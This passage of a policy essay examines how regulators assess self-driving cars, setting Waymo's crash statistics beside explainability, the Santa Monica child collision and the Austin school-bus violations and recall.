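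The UK government considered a principle on explainability and concluded that other parts of the system could deal with explainability better. The Act provides for independent investigations and gives the authorities powers to demand data, but someone still has to write the missing requirement for explainability. According to guidance from the University of York, existing laws on explaining automated decisions are too general and do not specify what self-driving cars must explain, or to whom.

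American federal regulators do not approve self-driving systems before launch. Companies must report crashes, and NHTSA can investigate defects and oversee recalls. The agency can also demand explanations from companies, as it did in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about its cars' behaviour near school buses. States set their own traffic laws and permit requirements, which allowed California to bar Waymo from its freeways in November.

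### A laboratory on public roads

Eriksson argues that European regulators responded to opaque software by changing what they test. They restrict the car to an operational design domain and evaluate the whole system's behaviour in scenarios instead of examining how each component works. They also rely on road tests and on surveillance after the car goes on sale, so testing never really finishes. In Eriksson's view, approval leaves the uncertainties unresolved, and the public become subjects of an experiment.

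The person behind the van did not volunteer, though learner drivers also practise on public roads. The stronger complaint concerns how much a company leaves to be discovered there. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system demonstrated 6 of 14 behavioural competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for an average human driver. It is not a commercial robotaxi, but the study shows that outside testers can find serious weaknesses before they endanger pedestrians.

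Value-sensitive design suggests that, in the experiment that remains, the company should publish the measures in the last column of the trace table as well as collect complaints from the street. It should also announce in advance which results would stop the service, because monitoring without a stopping rule mostly benefits the company.

### The record of a driverless fleet

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

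| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | About 1,020 | About 180 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The overall reduction would still be about 74% if Waymo did not raise the figure for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Insurance data also show a reduction. The British consultation cites a study of 25.3 million miles, using data from Waymo, that found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

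The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries is less precise. It is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58, and Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot get the police report in time. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction to about 90%, still a very large improvement.

This is strong evidence that the fleet injures fewer people than average drivers would on the same streets, but it isn't evidence about Tesla's or Zoox's cars. The benchmark also differs from the British and UN standards, which use a careful and competent driver, whereas the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

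Britain's draft contains no numerical target, although some people asked for one. The government's reasons are that there are too few self-driving cars in the country to produce reliable figures, that crash rates vary between types of road, and that the result would arrive long after the decision to authorise the car. Waymo similarly distinguishes its crash record, which it calls "retrospective validation", from its safety case, which addresses whether the car is ready.

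### Who disappears in the average

The driver behind the robotaxi benefits least. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that their share is higher because their rate fell by less than the average for all crashes. Still, a team that plans to have its car slow down at every half-hidden crossing should check whether braking earlier and more gently would reduce front-to-rear crashes.

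An overall reduction in crashes can hide a higher risk for a small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wheelchair users account for 2 of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes and for 3 of Waymo's 7. Their risk would have risen by half, while the overall figure still showed a 93% reduction. Three crashes are also too few to support a firm conclusion, and waiting for more data would mean waiting for more people to get hurt. An assessor applying Principle 6 should therefore ask for track tests with wheelchairs, children and slow walkers, and for near misses sorted by group.

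Some hazards, such as a few cars driving into deep water, are too rare to have much effect on a rate calculated over 271 million miles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the notice for the flooding recall in May, Waymo explains that on faster roads a car might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. The comparison also excludes freeways, because the human figures cover only surface streets. California therefore could not have used the company's best-known safety figures to foresee cars entering freeway work zones.

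### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica. The federal crash investigators' preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), is based on video from the school and the car. The girl got out of the last of five cars queueing at a stop sign in the opposite lane and ran across the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph, and the speed limit was 25 mph. It braked but struck her with its front right corner, and she reported minor injuries.

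The collision closely resembles the running example. The car was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s), just under the 7.8 m/s cap, and still hit a child who came out from behind a stopped vehicle. The requirement in the trace table would not have applied, because there was no marked crossing.

In a statement quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, Waymo said its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car's quick reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

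With the running example's reaction time of 0.5 s and braking rate of 5 m/s², a car that slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have first detected her about 9 m away. A car travelling at 16 mph could have stopped in that distance. This is only an illustration, since the true values are in Waymo's data and may differ, but it shows how much can depend on the speed a car chooses before it detects anyone.

The public record does not yet show why the car was travelling at 17 mph. It had recently turned at a junction and was about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. It may have been holding that speed because of the queue and the school, or it may have been accelerating to 25 mph. Video looks the same in both cases. A log like the BDI agent's could distinguish them because it would record which plan was running. If a learned model set the speed, investigators could rerun the scene without the queue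 and see whether the car went faster.

In its *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA opened a separate federal investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" and how Waymo intended it to behave near schools at drop-off time. Those are questions about norms and reasons. Waymo's comparison with a human driver "in this same situation" does not answer them if the imagined driver was also driving at 17 mph, because a careful driver might have passed a line of cars outside a school more slowly.

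In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The University of York uses the crash, in which the car did not recognise a pedestrian, to argue for cars that can explain their decisions. Federal investigators found from the car's recorded data that its software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. If they had only had video, they might have blamed the sensors for failing to detect her.

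### Can a good record replace an inspectable decision?

There is a serious case for relying on the safety record. Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than with human drivers. In late 2025 the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week. If those miles replaced ordinary human driving, each week of delay while engineers made the software more explainable would have led to about six more injury crashes.

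This argument leaves out traffic violations that injure no one. By December 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its stopped buses, including one with a student still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo reported no injuries, so its injury statistics don't include these incidents.

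Waymo found a cause by examining its cars' decisions, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains its explanation. The company had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what others intended to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then determined that they were blocking it and drove on to get out of its way.

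In rulebook terms, the requirement to get out of a bus's way had overridden the requirement to wait for the children. That priority was in the software before August, but it did not cause this fault until the software made a new, mistaken prediction. An assessor who checked only the change to prediction, or only the priorities, could easily have missed the danger. A trace table would have helped by showing that both requirements applied to the same bus.

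The record would also have come too late. Even with no serious-injury crashes, a new release must drive about 14 million miles before anyone can be 95% confident that it has a lower rate of them than Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. At 2 million miles a week, that takes seven weeks, about as long as the faulty release was in general use before the company began replacing it.

The correction that Waymo finished installing on 17 November 2025 addressed a real cause, but it did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). To a bystander, this looked much like the earlier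 violations, but the exchange with the remote worker points to a different remedy, such as better training, a clearer video image, or a rule that the car remains stopped while it detects an extended stop arm.

In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall was adequate, because most of the violations it was reviewing came after the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

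In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what should make a company stop operating when it has proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running, and the company refused. Waymo's overall safety record was a good reason not to shut down the whole service, but a poor reason to refuse a pause of a few hours a day in one district, because children at those bus stops faced a known fault that the overall record did not measure.
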